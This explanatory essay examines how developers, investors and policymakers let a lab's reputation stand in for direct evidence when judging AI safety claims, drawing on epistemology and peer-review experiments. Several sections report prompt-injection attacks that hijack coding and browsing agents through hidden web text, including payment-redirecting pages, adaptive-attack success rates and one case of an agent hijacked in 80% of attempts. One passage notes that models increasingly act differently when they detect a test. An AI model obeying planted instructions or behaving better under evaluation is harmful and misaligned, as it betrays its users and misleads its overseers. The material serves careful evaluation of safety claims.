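# How reputation substitutes for evidence when practitioners judge AI safety claims

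## AI safety claims and the two ways of checking them

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not cause a given harm, or that a safeguard prevents that harm, under stated or implied conditions. Companies make such claims with almost every release, often briefly. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than an earlier one and referred readers to a fuller document for details.

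The practitioners who then have to act on the claim at work are developers who build with a product or buy it, investors who fund its maker, and policymakers who decide what the maker may do. They can judge the claim by direct evidence about the system, such as test results, audit findings and incident records. They can also judge it by reputation cues, which are facts about where the claim came from or how others received it, such as a researcher's name, a lab's brand, a download count or a badge on a website. Many judgments use both, which becomes a problem when practitioners rely on a cue to answer a question that only direct evidence could answer.

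Much of what researchers know about reputation's influence comes from studying how scientists review each other's papers, which models programmers download, and how venture investors choose companies. Applying those results to AI safety claims requires an extra inference, sometimes a large one.

### What one claim leaves open

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes code, runs commands and looks things up online with little supervision, and says that the agent resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. OpenAI explains that the attacker embeds instructions in content that the agent processes, and the agent then serves the attacker instead of the user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need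 access to the user's conversation, only a way to put text where the agent will look. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026, is detailed enough to show how much the answer to whether the agent resists can vary. All figures below are for that model.

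| Setting and attacker | Attempts that succeeded, without injection safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with them | Scenarios broken at least once, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 |

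A salesperson could quote 0% and a critic 57%, and both would be quoting the card correctly.

Much of the spread comes from differences in the attacker. Both coding tests used Shade, an automated tool that the security company Gray Swan trains to find successful attacks. The stronger version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against a fixed list of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan picked from public hacking contests, the same model failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

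Testing agents against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate their safety. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, first with the original planted text and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to each agent's responses. The original text worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, and the adaptive attacks worked on 31% to 95%. Fixed attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 (0.49% against 2.05%), but adaptive attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5 (65% against 31%). A buyer who compared the two on the fixed attacks would have chosen the agent that was more vulnerable to adaptive ones. Readers need, at a minimum, success rates broken down by the number of attempts the attacker had, as *AutoPI* (2026) reports them.

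The test setting matters about as much. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, another Anthropic model, in 129 browser scenarios. In the September card's coding tests, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 on 91% of attempts without injection safeguards and 18% with them. Anthropic published both results, and they do not contradict each other. But a coding agent that reads web pages falls somewhere between the two tests, and a buyer who has seen only the headline will not know about the coding test.

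In the older coding test, 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one of 200 attempts worked in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). If every attempt had the same 9% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, yet nine held. The risk therefore depends heavily on the scenario, and an average over someone else's scenarios is a poor guide to one's own. A listener may also not notice that a failure rate refers to a different type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user types the malicious instruction, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, where the instruction arrives in a web page or file. Only the indirect rate is relevant to the coding agent's claim.

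Makers also decide what counts as a failure, so their failure rates leave out any outcome they do not regard as one. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that an outside researcher had hijacked Anthropic's coding agent in up to 80% of his attempts, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house, but Gray Swan ran the fixed-list benchmark and built the coding attacker. Outside testing also has limits. Gray Swan found that it had labelled some of its earlier runs for Anthropic "without thinking" when the model was in fact reasoning before it answered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that Gray Swan also tested with Shade, warns readers to compare models with caution because the attacker had trained against Claude models.

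The term "the model" is also ambiguous, because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Fable 5.1's filters for dangerous cybersecurity content trigger. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In the second, it handled about 64%, and every successful attack came through it. None came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The 57% in the table therefore largely reflects Opus 4.8, which the claim doesn't name. Testing the two models together is still right, because customers get the same combination.

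AI models and the tests used to check them both change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor ten weeks after the September card. The Decoder reported Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0%. The September card gives 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

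### Tests, audits and documents

Judging a safeguard starts with a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. For the coding agent, the attacker might be a stranger who can edit a public web page, knows nothing about the buyer's set-up and gets one try per visit. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its coding tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker could practise on the actual test scenarios and had many attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, so the 57% figure does not predict what a customer will experience. A threat model lets people interpret a test result, but it contains no evidence about how the system behaves.

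That evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluation can prove that an attack works but cannot prove that none does. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, noted that 6,000 failed injection attempts guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. A common rule of thumb in statistics (divide three by the number of tries) would put the true success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like the ones who tried. OpenAI likewise conceded, in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so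 good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines its systems, records or practices against stated claims or standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that this requires deep access to non-public information, because published material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. With that access, an auditor can find differences between what a company says and what it does. The auditor cannot vouch for anything outside the agreed scope, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices, do some of the same work, often with much less access.

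Most practitioners encounter all this through documents. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, uses, test results and limits. A system card is a long report that a lab publishes with a major model, covering its abilities, risks and safeguards; the one for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both can contain direct evidence, but they can't show what the developer chose not to test or publish, and those choices vary widely. When VentureBeat compared four labs' documents from spring 2026, Anthropic's system card covered prompt injection in four settings, OpenAI's gave a single score on known attacks, and Google's model card contained no injection test. Meta had no card for a closed model, and its one injection test was a public set of 97 tasks. The results were too different for a buyer to compare, even with plenty of time.

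A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on whether a company's security controls meet set criteria, and companies often show it to customers as a credential. It can show, for instance, that the company limits which employees can open customer data. It does not show whether a language model will follow an instruction planted in a web page, so the maker of the coding agent could have a clean SOC 2 report even if its agent failed every test in the table above.

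### Who has to decide

Developers and buyers decide whether to use the agent and what it can access. They typically have days or weeks to do this, alongside other work. They can run the product and, if they have the skill, attack it themselves, but they cannot inspect its training or the maker's internal test logs. When a hijacked agent leaks a password, the buyer's company takes the first loss, and its customers may lose more.

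Investors decide whether to fund the agent's maker, and on what terms. The deal's timetable sets their deadline. They can ask founders for documents that no customer sees, but this access is of limited use to a fund where nobody can interpret a red-teaming log. Investors can lose their stake, but harm to the agent's users affects them only to the extent that it lowers the company's value.

Policymakers decide what AI makers must disclose, which products a government may buy and when to intervene. They may have months or years to decide, and sometimes legal power to demand records, yet Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. The public suffers most of the harm when policymakers make a mistake, whether they do too much or too little. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so early rules may entrench measures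 that do not work and late ones may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma".

These are typical positions, but a bank with its own security laboratory is better placed than a three-person start-up. All the groups are distant from the system. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders bear the risks of outcomes they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

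### Why reputation takes the place of checking

Checking a safety claim takes a lot of work. Shade's coding test involves 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 attempts for every configuration of every model, and somebody has to train the attacker first. Developers also control access for outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues describe this access as a matter of bespoke contracts, in which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Expertise is scarce as well. The figures for Fable 5.1 are public, but to make much sense of them, a reader has to know why a rate per attempt differs from a rate per scenario and what a fallback model is.

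Harm may also appear late or not at all. A hijacked agent can complete the user's task as usual and show no sign of the attack in its final answer. Someone who relied on the maker's reputation may therefore go months without learning that their trust was misplaced.

A practitioner needs to know whether an agent will follow planted text while it works on their code, but it is easier to judge whether the company behind the agent is serious. Substitution means answering the easier question and treating the harder one as settled. OpenAI says it wants people to trust its browser agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague". But people come to trust colleagues by working with them and seeing what goes wrong. A new customer has no such history with the agent, only an impression of the company.

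Reputation can also help a buyer decide how far to believe a test result, which is much easier to defend than using it in place of one. A buyer who admires the coding agent's maker might also read its injection test results and notice that the scenarios look little like her own systems. She cannot rerun the tests, but the maker's history of publishing unflattering numbers makes her more confident that it reported these honestly. She still keeps the agent away from production passwords. A buyer at another firm sees the same respected name and a SOC 2 badge, treats the reputation as though it were a test result, and gives the agent the access of a senior engineer.

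Direct evidence can become a cue in the same way. "Tested by Gray Swan" gives a buyer little evidence unless she goes on to read which attacks Gray Swan ran. One way to tell whether she is relying on the name or the results is to imagine different results under the same name. If the maker had reported that attacks succeeded 57% of the time instead of 1%, a buyer who read the results would have changed her plans, while a buyer who relied on the name would have signed the same contract.

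## When a good reputation counts as evidence

A company's name counts as evidence for its safety claim if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures this difference, is the probability of hearing the claim if the product is safe divided by the probability of hearing it if the product is unsafe. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds that the product is safe by five, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however famous the company is. So a buyer who relies on a company's name needs some reason to think the company would have said something different about an unsafe product.

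### A novice between two experts

Such reasons are hardest to find when respected people disagree. Suppose one security researcher tells the buyer that a coding agent resists planted instructions, and another tells her that it doesn't. In *Experts*, a philosophy paper that set the terms for most later work on this problem, Goldman (2001) assumed that a novice like her would lack the time, money or ability to become an expert before she had to decide. He listed five things she could still use to judge between the two researchers: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

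Listening to experts argue helps outsiders less than one might hope. Outsiders can check some of what an expert says, such as the number of scenarios in a test, but there is much they can't check, such as whether the attacker in those scenarios was any good. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the substance can still learn something from watching the exchange. If one researcher answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is a modest sign that the first knows more. He was warier of speed and polish, because coaching can produce both. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives even the modest sign almost no weight, since a quack may debate as well as a real expert or better.

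Agreement among experts is easier for the buyer to check, but Goldman's main contribution was to show when the number of experts who agree adds no evidence. Suppose expert X believes the agent is safe and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that X is right by the probability that Y agrees when X is right, divided by the probability that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true if Y repeats X's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, but does so equally often whether it is true or false. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y might have caught X's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by testing X's reasons before accepting them.

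Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that grants a doctorate vouches that the holder has mastered the methods and facts it considers basic, so the degree can't be more reliable than the judgment of those who award it. Grundmann adds that degrees and prizes mostly certify past expertise. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

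On interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone skewed a result, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. But unless nearly all those drugs were good value, a reader learned little from another favourable company-funded analysis.

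Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't, and an onlooker can discover this without learning any astronomy. An onlooker can judge mechanics the same way, by whether their repairs work. Proven experts can then train people and vouch for others, which extends the evidence to people whose own records nobody has checked. But a novice may not be able to get the record in time. Goldman pointed out that a juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the witnesses.

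### When the experts share an employer

Now suppose that both researchers, and the colleagues who side with each of them, work for the agent's maker or depend on its grants. Goldman did not work through this case, but some of his five sources of evidence remain more reliable in it than others.

When two researchers share an employer, their agreement loses the most value as evidence. They may have the same internal data and the same reasons for optimism, so they are less likely to catch each other's mistakes. The buyer also can't use their interests to decide which of them to trust more, because both gain from reassuring her. Knowing this should lower her trust in reassurance from either researcher and raise her trust in a warning, which the researcher had reason to keep quiet.

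Credentials the researchers earned elsewhere are still evidence of their skill, but they don't show that the researchers are free to speak. A senior title at the company adds little, since the company awarded it. An argument is still useful to the extent that the buyer can check it, because a test she reruns herself doesn't depend on who paid for the original. But if both researchers rely on the same unpublished data, debate between them won't expose an error in that data.

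Track records are the most reliable kind of reputational evidence, provided that somebody outside the company decided what counted as an error. Even then, the buyer may be comparing two people who share a blind spot. Goldman worried about biases that affect a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating results to compete for funding. He thought novices would struggle to detect these biases, or to judge whether rival experts from outside the field were right to allege them.

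### Whether a novice can use these signs at all

Goldman was responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had written about epistemic dependence, which means believing something for reasons that only somebody else has. According to Goldman, Hardwig reached the more pessimistic conclusion that a layperson's trust in an expert is at least partly blind. Goldman accepted that the layperson usually lacks the expert's premises, can't judge how well they support the conclusion and doesn't know the main objections. But even if the buyer lacks the researcher's reasons for thinking the agent is safe, she can have her own reasons for thinking that the researcher has good ones.

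Experts depend on each other in the same way. Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that scientists typically can't replicate their co-authors' part of the work and have to trust their co-authors to have done it conscientiously. Anthropic was in this position when it relied on Gray Swan to label test runs correctly, and some of the labels were wrong.

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people already use them. But he argues that a novice can't use them to find out whom to trust in the first place, because applying each one takes expertise she lacks. She would have to know how much deference is normal in a field to judge whether its experts agree too readily. A biologist properly relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it, and the proper amount of reliance differs even between branches of one subject. The novice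 would also have to compare the influence of corporate money with that of academic competition for grants and prestige to judge experts' interests. The tobacco industry made this harder by paying for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. In long-running disputes, both sides can also produce people with excellent credentials.

Levy's point about track records applies especially to safeguards. He says a driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but this is poor evidence that the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. A filter against planted instructions raises a similar problem. Levy observes that anyone can tell whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense. But a hijacked agent may finish its task normally, so a year without a known incident could mean that the filter is good or that attacks succeeded and nobody noticed.

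Levy concludes that people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors. Similarly, a buyer who trusts a lab will probably trust the outside evaluator it recommends. This works well if the original trust was sound, but it doesn't correct misplaced trust.

Grundmann offers a way round this difficulty, though he was not replying to Levy. He advises laypeople to start from science as an institution instead of rating individuals. When science works properly, it selects its members by training and open competition, admits rival positions and rewards criticism. Membership is therefore a rough sign of competence, and broad agreement among members who judge independently is a good sign of truth. The layperson should withdraw her trust if she learns that the institution has broken its own rules, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.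 Levy could answer that people in a bitter dispute disagree about whether the rules have been broken. Safety claims also vary in how well they have been tested. Independent researchers can establish that language models in general are vulnerable to planted instructions, but a company's statement about last week's release has usually not faced anything like open scientific competition. Grundmann's method therefore gives the buyer better grounds for believing the general finding than for believing the statement.

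Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, criticize Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs*, which they read as defending uncritical deference to whomever one's own community regards as an authority. They argue that deference helps a group only if its members discriminate between sources. They borrow Levy's example of nineteenth-century explorers who dismissed life-saving dietary advice from indigenous people. Those explorers relied on other people's word for navigation and much else, but went wrong by refusing to take it from outsiders. A software company makes the same mistake if it acts on vulnerability reports from famous laboratories and ignores those from unknown researchers.

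Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replied that he had never defended uncritical deference. People already weigh how competent a source is, whether it has an interest in misleading them and how plausible its statement was to begin with. He allows that laypeople can sometimes see that experts are wrong, but says they should be very slow to think so and should never decide it without help from others with the expertise. This is sensible advice for a buyer who hears a company describe a successful hijacking as intended behaviour. The description might be an excuse or a defensible definition, and she should ask a security specialist before deciding which.

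It also suggests the best reply to Levy's 2024 paper. He is probably right about public controversies that have lasted for decades, but many practitioners are not in Goldman's position. They can hire their own expert, and they can turn part of the question into something they can observe, such as whether the agent sent a dummy password to an outside server during a trial. Levy concedes that some records are this easy to read, and adds that disputes about them tend not to last. This gives a buyer reason to look for such records first. If she finds none and can't afford her own expert, Levy's objection stands, and her judgment of the claim will be only as good as the trust she started with.

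Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert opinion is generally weak evidence, because experts fall for largely the same biases as novices. He cites a 1994 study which found that expert programmers, like beginners, tended to test software with data that supported what they already believed about it. That is a good reason to want testers who are trying to break the product, but it doesn't show that experts' opinions are worthless, because experts can share novices' biases and still know much more. Mizrahi asks who would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time. But a source that is right 55% of the time about both safe and unsafe products has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is poor but better than nothing.

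### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

If the buyer has everything the researcher knew and can judge it all for herself, the researcher's name should stop mattering. This is called screening off, where having one piece of evidence makes another uninformative.

An agent's safety affects its test results, and those results affect what the researcher concludes. A buyer who hears only the conclusion has to infer the probable results from it, and then infer from those whether the agent is safe. If she already has the results, the researcher's opinion gives her no further information, because it was connected to the agent only through them.

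Suppose 90% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe agents pass a test. A researcher who knows only the result endorses 95% of the agents that pass and 30% of those that fail. If a buyer starts at even odds and hears only the endorsement, she should put the probability that the agent is safe at 0.67. If she then sees that it passed, the probability is 0.82, the same as it would be without the endorsement. If she sees that it failed, the probability is 0.11, and no endorsement from this researcher can raise it. In symbols, P(safe | result, endorsement) = P(safe | result). But someone who already has the endorsement still learns a lot from the result, which moves her estimate from 0.67 to 0.82 or 0.11.

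A reader who has checked an entire argument is making a mistake if they still rate it higher because its author is famous. This is a form of status bias, which means judging identical work differently because of its author's standing.

The condition is demanding, though, because the reader must have the whole argument and be able to check each step. A computer-verified mathematical proof comes close to meeting it. Safety claims usually fall short, partly because published documents leave out some of the evidence. An experienced and honest researcher is more likely to have looked for the missing evidence and to have changed her mind if it counted against the claim. Her reputation is therefore still some evidence, even to a reader who has read everything published.

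The other difficulty is that a buyer may have the full test log and still be unable to tell whether the attacks in it were serious. Levy makes a similar point in a reply to a fellow philosopher, Hrishikesh Joshi, arguing that laypeople can't assess whether experts have answered an objection adequately. Concluding that an agent is safe also requires a judgment about attacks that nobody tried. That judgment comes from years of seeing how systems fail, and a reader without that experience has to take some of it on trust.

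Claims that a product is unsafe meet the condition much more easily. If a stranger publishes a web page that hijacks the agent, the buyer can test it on a copy of the agent. If the attack works, it doesn't matter who wrote it. A buyer therefore has good reason to consider the source when she is told a product is safe, but much less reason when a warning comes with an attack she can run.

### What a name is worth in numbers

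A buyer usually has only part of the argument, so the source's reputation still counts as some evidence. A model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann helps estimate how much. In the model, a source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source says "safe" only when the product is safe. An unreliable source says "safe" with probability a, whether or not the product is safe.

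If the product is safe, the buyer can hear "safe" from a reliable source or from an unreliable one, with a total probability of r + (1−r)a. If the product is unsafe, she can hear it only from an unreliable source, with probability (1−r)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(r + (1−r)a) / ((1−r)a).

The values below are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Let a be 0.9, since an unreliable seller will nearly always call its product safe, and let the buyer start at a probability of 0.5. A strong reputation, with r = 0.8, has a ratio of 0.98/0.18, or about 5.4, and raises her probability to 0.84. A weak reputation, with r = 0.4, has a ratio of 0.94/0.54, or about 1.7, and raises it only to 0.64.

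The buyer can also use the test from the previous example, which 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass. A pass has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. This time the buyer can multiply the two ratios, because the source is supposed to know things about the product that the test doesn't measure. The table gives the probability that the product is safe after each combination of evidence.

| Evidence the buyer has | Strong name (r = 0.8) | Weak name (r = 0.4) |
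|---|---|---|
| The source says "safe" | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus an endorsement copied from it | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus a second source that is reliable only if the first is | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus an equally good independent source | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| The source says "safe" and the product passes the test | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| The source says "safe" and the product fails the test | 0.40 | 0.18 |

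In this example, a strong reputation is slightly better evidence than the test, with a ratio of 5.4 against 4.5. Under probability theory, direct evidence is not automatically stronger than reputation. Passing a test is weak evidence if nearly every product passes it, as with a test built from the fixed attacks in the BrowseSafe++ study, which seldom worked on any agent.

The copied endorsement adds nothing, for the reason Goldman gave. Once the first source says "safe", the copy is certain to follow whether or not the product is safe, so its ratio is 1/1. Suppose a buyer sees five endorsements, one from a weak name and four copied from it. If she takes them for five independent opinions, she will multiply the odds by 1.7 five times and arrive at a probability of 0.94, when the right answer is 0.64.

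The third row covers two sources who share an employer. It assumes that either both are reliable or neither is, and that two unreliable sources still choose what to say independently. When the reputation is strong, the second opinion raises the probability from 0.84 to 0.86, whereas an independent one would have raised it to 0.97.

A maker's report of its own test results has the same weakness. If an unreliable maker would announce a pass nine times out of ten regardless of the result, in this model the announcement adds nothing to the maker's statement that the product is safe. The figure of 4.5 applies only if the buyer has a reason besides the maker's word to believe the result.

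A warning would change the buyer's belief more than a reassurance. The source with the strong name would call about 82% of unsafe products unsafe but only 2% of safe ones, so its warning is 41 times as likely when the product is unsafe. A single warning from it would lower her probability that the product is safe from 0.5 to about 0.02. A warning from the source with the weak name would lower it to 0.12, still a bigger change than that source's reassurance produced.

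The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that a reliable source never errs, but real experts do, so it somewhat overstates how much a good reputation counts as evidence. The result also depends on the buyer's starting belief. If she starts at 0.2, perhaps because most of the agents she has tried were vulnerable, she reaches only 0.58 after hearing from the source with the strong reputation, and 0.86 after the test as well.

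### How sure a decision has to be

Whether 0.84 is enough depends on what the buyer stands to gain or lose. Suppose she gains 100 from adopting the tool if it is safe, loses 1,000 if it isn't, and gets nothing if she turns it down. If p is the probability that the tool is safe, adopting it is worth it on average when 100p is greater than 1,000(1−p). This requires p to be above about 0.91, so 0.84 is not enough here.

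If she has only the source's strong reputation to go on, she should decline the tool. She is right to trust the source, and the tool is very probably safe, but at a probability of 0.84 she can expect to lose about 71 by adopting it. If she can test it first, she will adopt it after a pass, which raises the probability to 0.96, and decline it after a failure. That plan has an expected value of about 45. Declining outright is worth nothing, so the test is worth about 45 to her.

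With the weak name, the same test is worth nothing to her. A pass would raise her confidence only to 0.89, still below the threshold, so she would decline whatever the result. She would need a second test whose errors were independent of the first test's. Two passes would raise her confidence to 0.97, and the pair of tests would be worth up to about 37. A good reputation can therefore make testing more worthwhile by bringing a buyer close enough to the threshold for one result to settle her decision.

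If the possible loss were only 100, the threshold would drop to 0.5. The strong name would be enough on its own and the test would be worth about 4, so a buyer could sensibly skip it. Someone can rely on the maker's name when choosing a tool to format a private notebook, but usually not when giving the same tool production passwords, even though the name is equally good evidence in both cases. The calculation covers only the buyer's own gains and losses, but it should also include her customers' losses, which raise the threshold.

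### Where a good name is informative

All of this depends on r, the probability that the source is reliable. Nobody publishes r, so a buyer has to estimate it from what she can find out about the source. A good reputation justifies a high estimate only in certain circumstances.

A good reputation can count as evidence on several conditions, one of which is that the source earned it on the kind of question now at issue. *Misplaced trust in expertise*, a philosophical paper on how people come to trust the wrong experts, discusses figures who promoted false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, including Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering work on mRNA vaccines. The paper distinguishes people who lack expertise altogether, experts who speak outside their field, and "rogue" experts, who have the right competence but still give systematically unreliable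 advice. Checking that a source's field matches the question screens out experts speaking outside their field, but not rogue experts. In AI, a researcher known for training image models has no special authority on instructions hidden in web pages. Similarly, a lab's record of building capable models is little evidence of how candidly it reports their failures.

People must also be able to see when the source gets something wrong. A company whose service keeps going down soon loses its reputation for dependability because every customer notices, but one whose agent occasionally leaks a password unnoticed may keep its good name for years. A brand gives its owner something to lose by misleading customers only if they are likely to find out. A mistake does not by itself disqualify a source. *Misplaced trust in expertise* contrasts two astronomers who were mistaken about canals on Mars. Giovanni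 Schiaparelli reported straight lines that the telescopes of his day did seem to show. Percival Lowell announced that intelligent aliens had dug them for irrigation, and trained astronomers of his time could already tell that he had no good grounds for this claim. A buyer reviewing a lab's past claims should ask whether the evidence of the time supported them and whether the lab stated its doubts.

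A reputation built on other people's opinions is better evidence when those people reached their opinions independently. A lab may be known for safety because many people have examined its work, or because many people have repeated what they heard. Investors can add to a company's reputation in the second way when they fund it because other investors have. The buyer can sometimes trace the praise back to whoever first did some checking. If all of it traces back to the company's own announcement, it counts as only one source.

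Finally, the source must sometimes say "unsafe". Suppose that half of all products in some category are unsafe, and that a company with the strong name (r = 0.8) calls five in a row safe. A reliable source would do that about 3% of the time and an unreliable one about 59% of the time. The buyer should cut her estimate of r from 0.8 to 0.17, and the company's sixth "safe" should raise her estimate that the product is safe only from 0.5 to 0.55. A company could fairly object that it abandons its unsafe products before release, so customers see only the safe ones. If so, there should be signs of it, such as a launch it delayed, a feature it restricted or an unfavorable test result it published. A buyer can look for those without technical training.

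## How a researcher's name changes the judgment of the same work

Researchers can measure how much weight people give a name by showing reviewers identical work under different names. The best such experiments come from peer review, in which experts read a scientific paper and advise an editor whether to publish it. None of these experiments involved an AI safety claim. But peer reviewers know the field, have the whole paper and should be judging only the work, so if a name still sways them, it probably also sways a buyer with less time and knowledge. A buyer has more to lose from a mistake, though, and may take more care.

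### The same paper under two names

Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations by the end of 2021. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. They wrote a finance paper together, and Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used it in an experiment, reported in *Nobel and novice*. A journal editor on the team invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and they returned 534 reports. Each reviewer saw Smith as the only author, Inoua as the only author, or no author. Nobody had posted the paper online, so the reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

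Some invitations also named an author, which could have affected who agreed to review. The main results therefore come from 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so they could have seen a name only on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
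| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The anonymous version shows that reviewers were both generous to Smith and harsh to Inoua. Compared with no name, Smith's name cut rejections by about 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised them by about 17. The two named versions alone would have shown a 43-point gap, but not how much of it came from each name. A buyer who learns to give less weight to fame may still dismiss a good vulnerability report because she has never heard of its author. The anonymous result isn't necessarily the right verdict on the paper, though, since reviewers can also misjudge work when they don't know who wrote it.

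The name also changed how reviewers answered specific questions. About 20% of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about 35% of those who saw no name and nearly 60% of those who saw Smith's. Smith's name also improved the ratings of the figures and tables. Huber and colleagues liken this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the judgment of an unrelated one. This is a problem for any buyer who scores a safety report on a form, because the separate marks for method, evidence and presentation may all reflect the same impression.

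Smith's name also attracted more reviewers. Of the researchers who replied to the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua, though the difference between the last two could be chance. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. Their penalty for an unknown author was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

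The experiment used only one paper and one pair of authors. The two names may also have suggested different nationalities or ethnic backgrounds to reviewers, so Inoua's obscurity may not explain the whole penalty. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers knew who the authors were. Other differences between the conferences could explain that result.

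### Planted errors and real submissions

Kanu Okike and colleagues tested whether reviewers are also less likely to notice mistakes in famous people's work. They wrote a fake study of communication during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it and sent it to reviewers with the help of an orthopaedics journal. One version named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as authors, and the other named nobody. Acceptance was the recommendation of 87% of reviewers who saw the names and 68% of those who didn't, according to Flemming, in *Does author prestige influence peer review?*

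In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that the 62 reviewers who saw the names also scored the study about one point higher out of ten than the 57 who did not. Reviewers in both groups found, on average, fewer than one of the five errors. Seeing the names raised the scores without measurably changing how closely reviewers read the study, but they found so few errors that the experiment could hardly have detected such a change. A reader commented below the interview that Okike's team had not varied prestige, since they compared famous names only with no names.

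Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. When reviewers could see the names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper that otherwise had a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation would then have a 41%, 40% or 47% chance, respectively.

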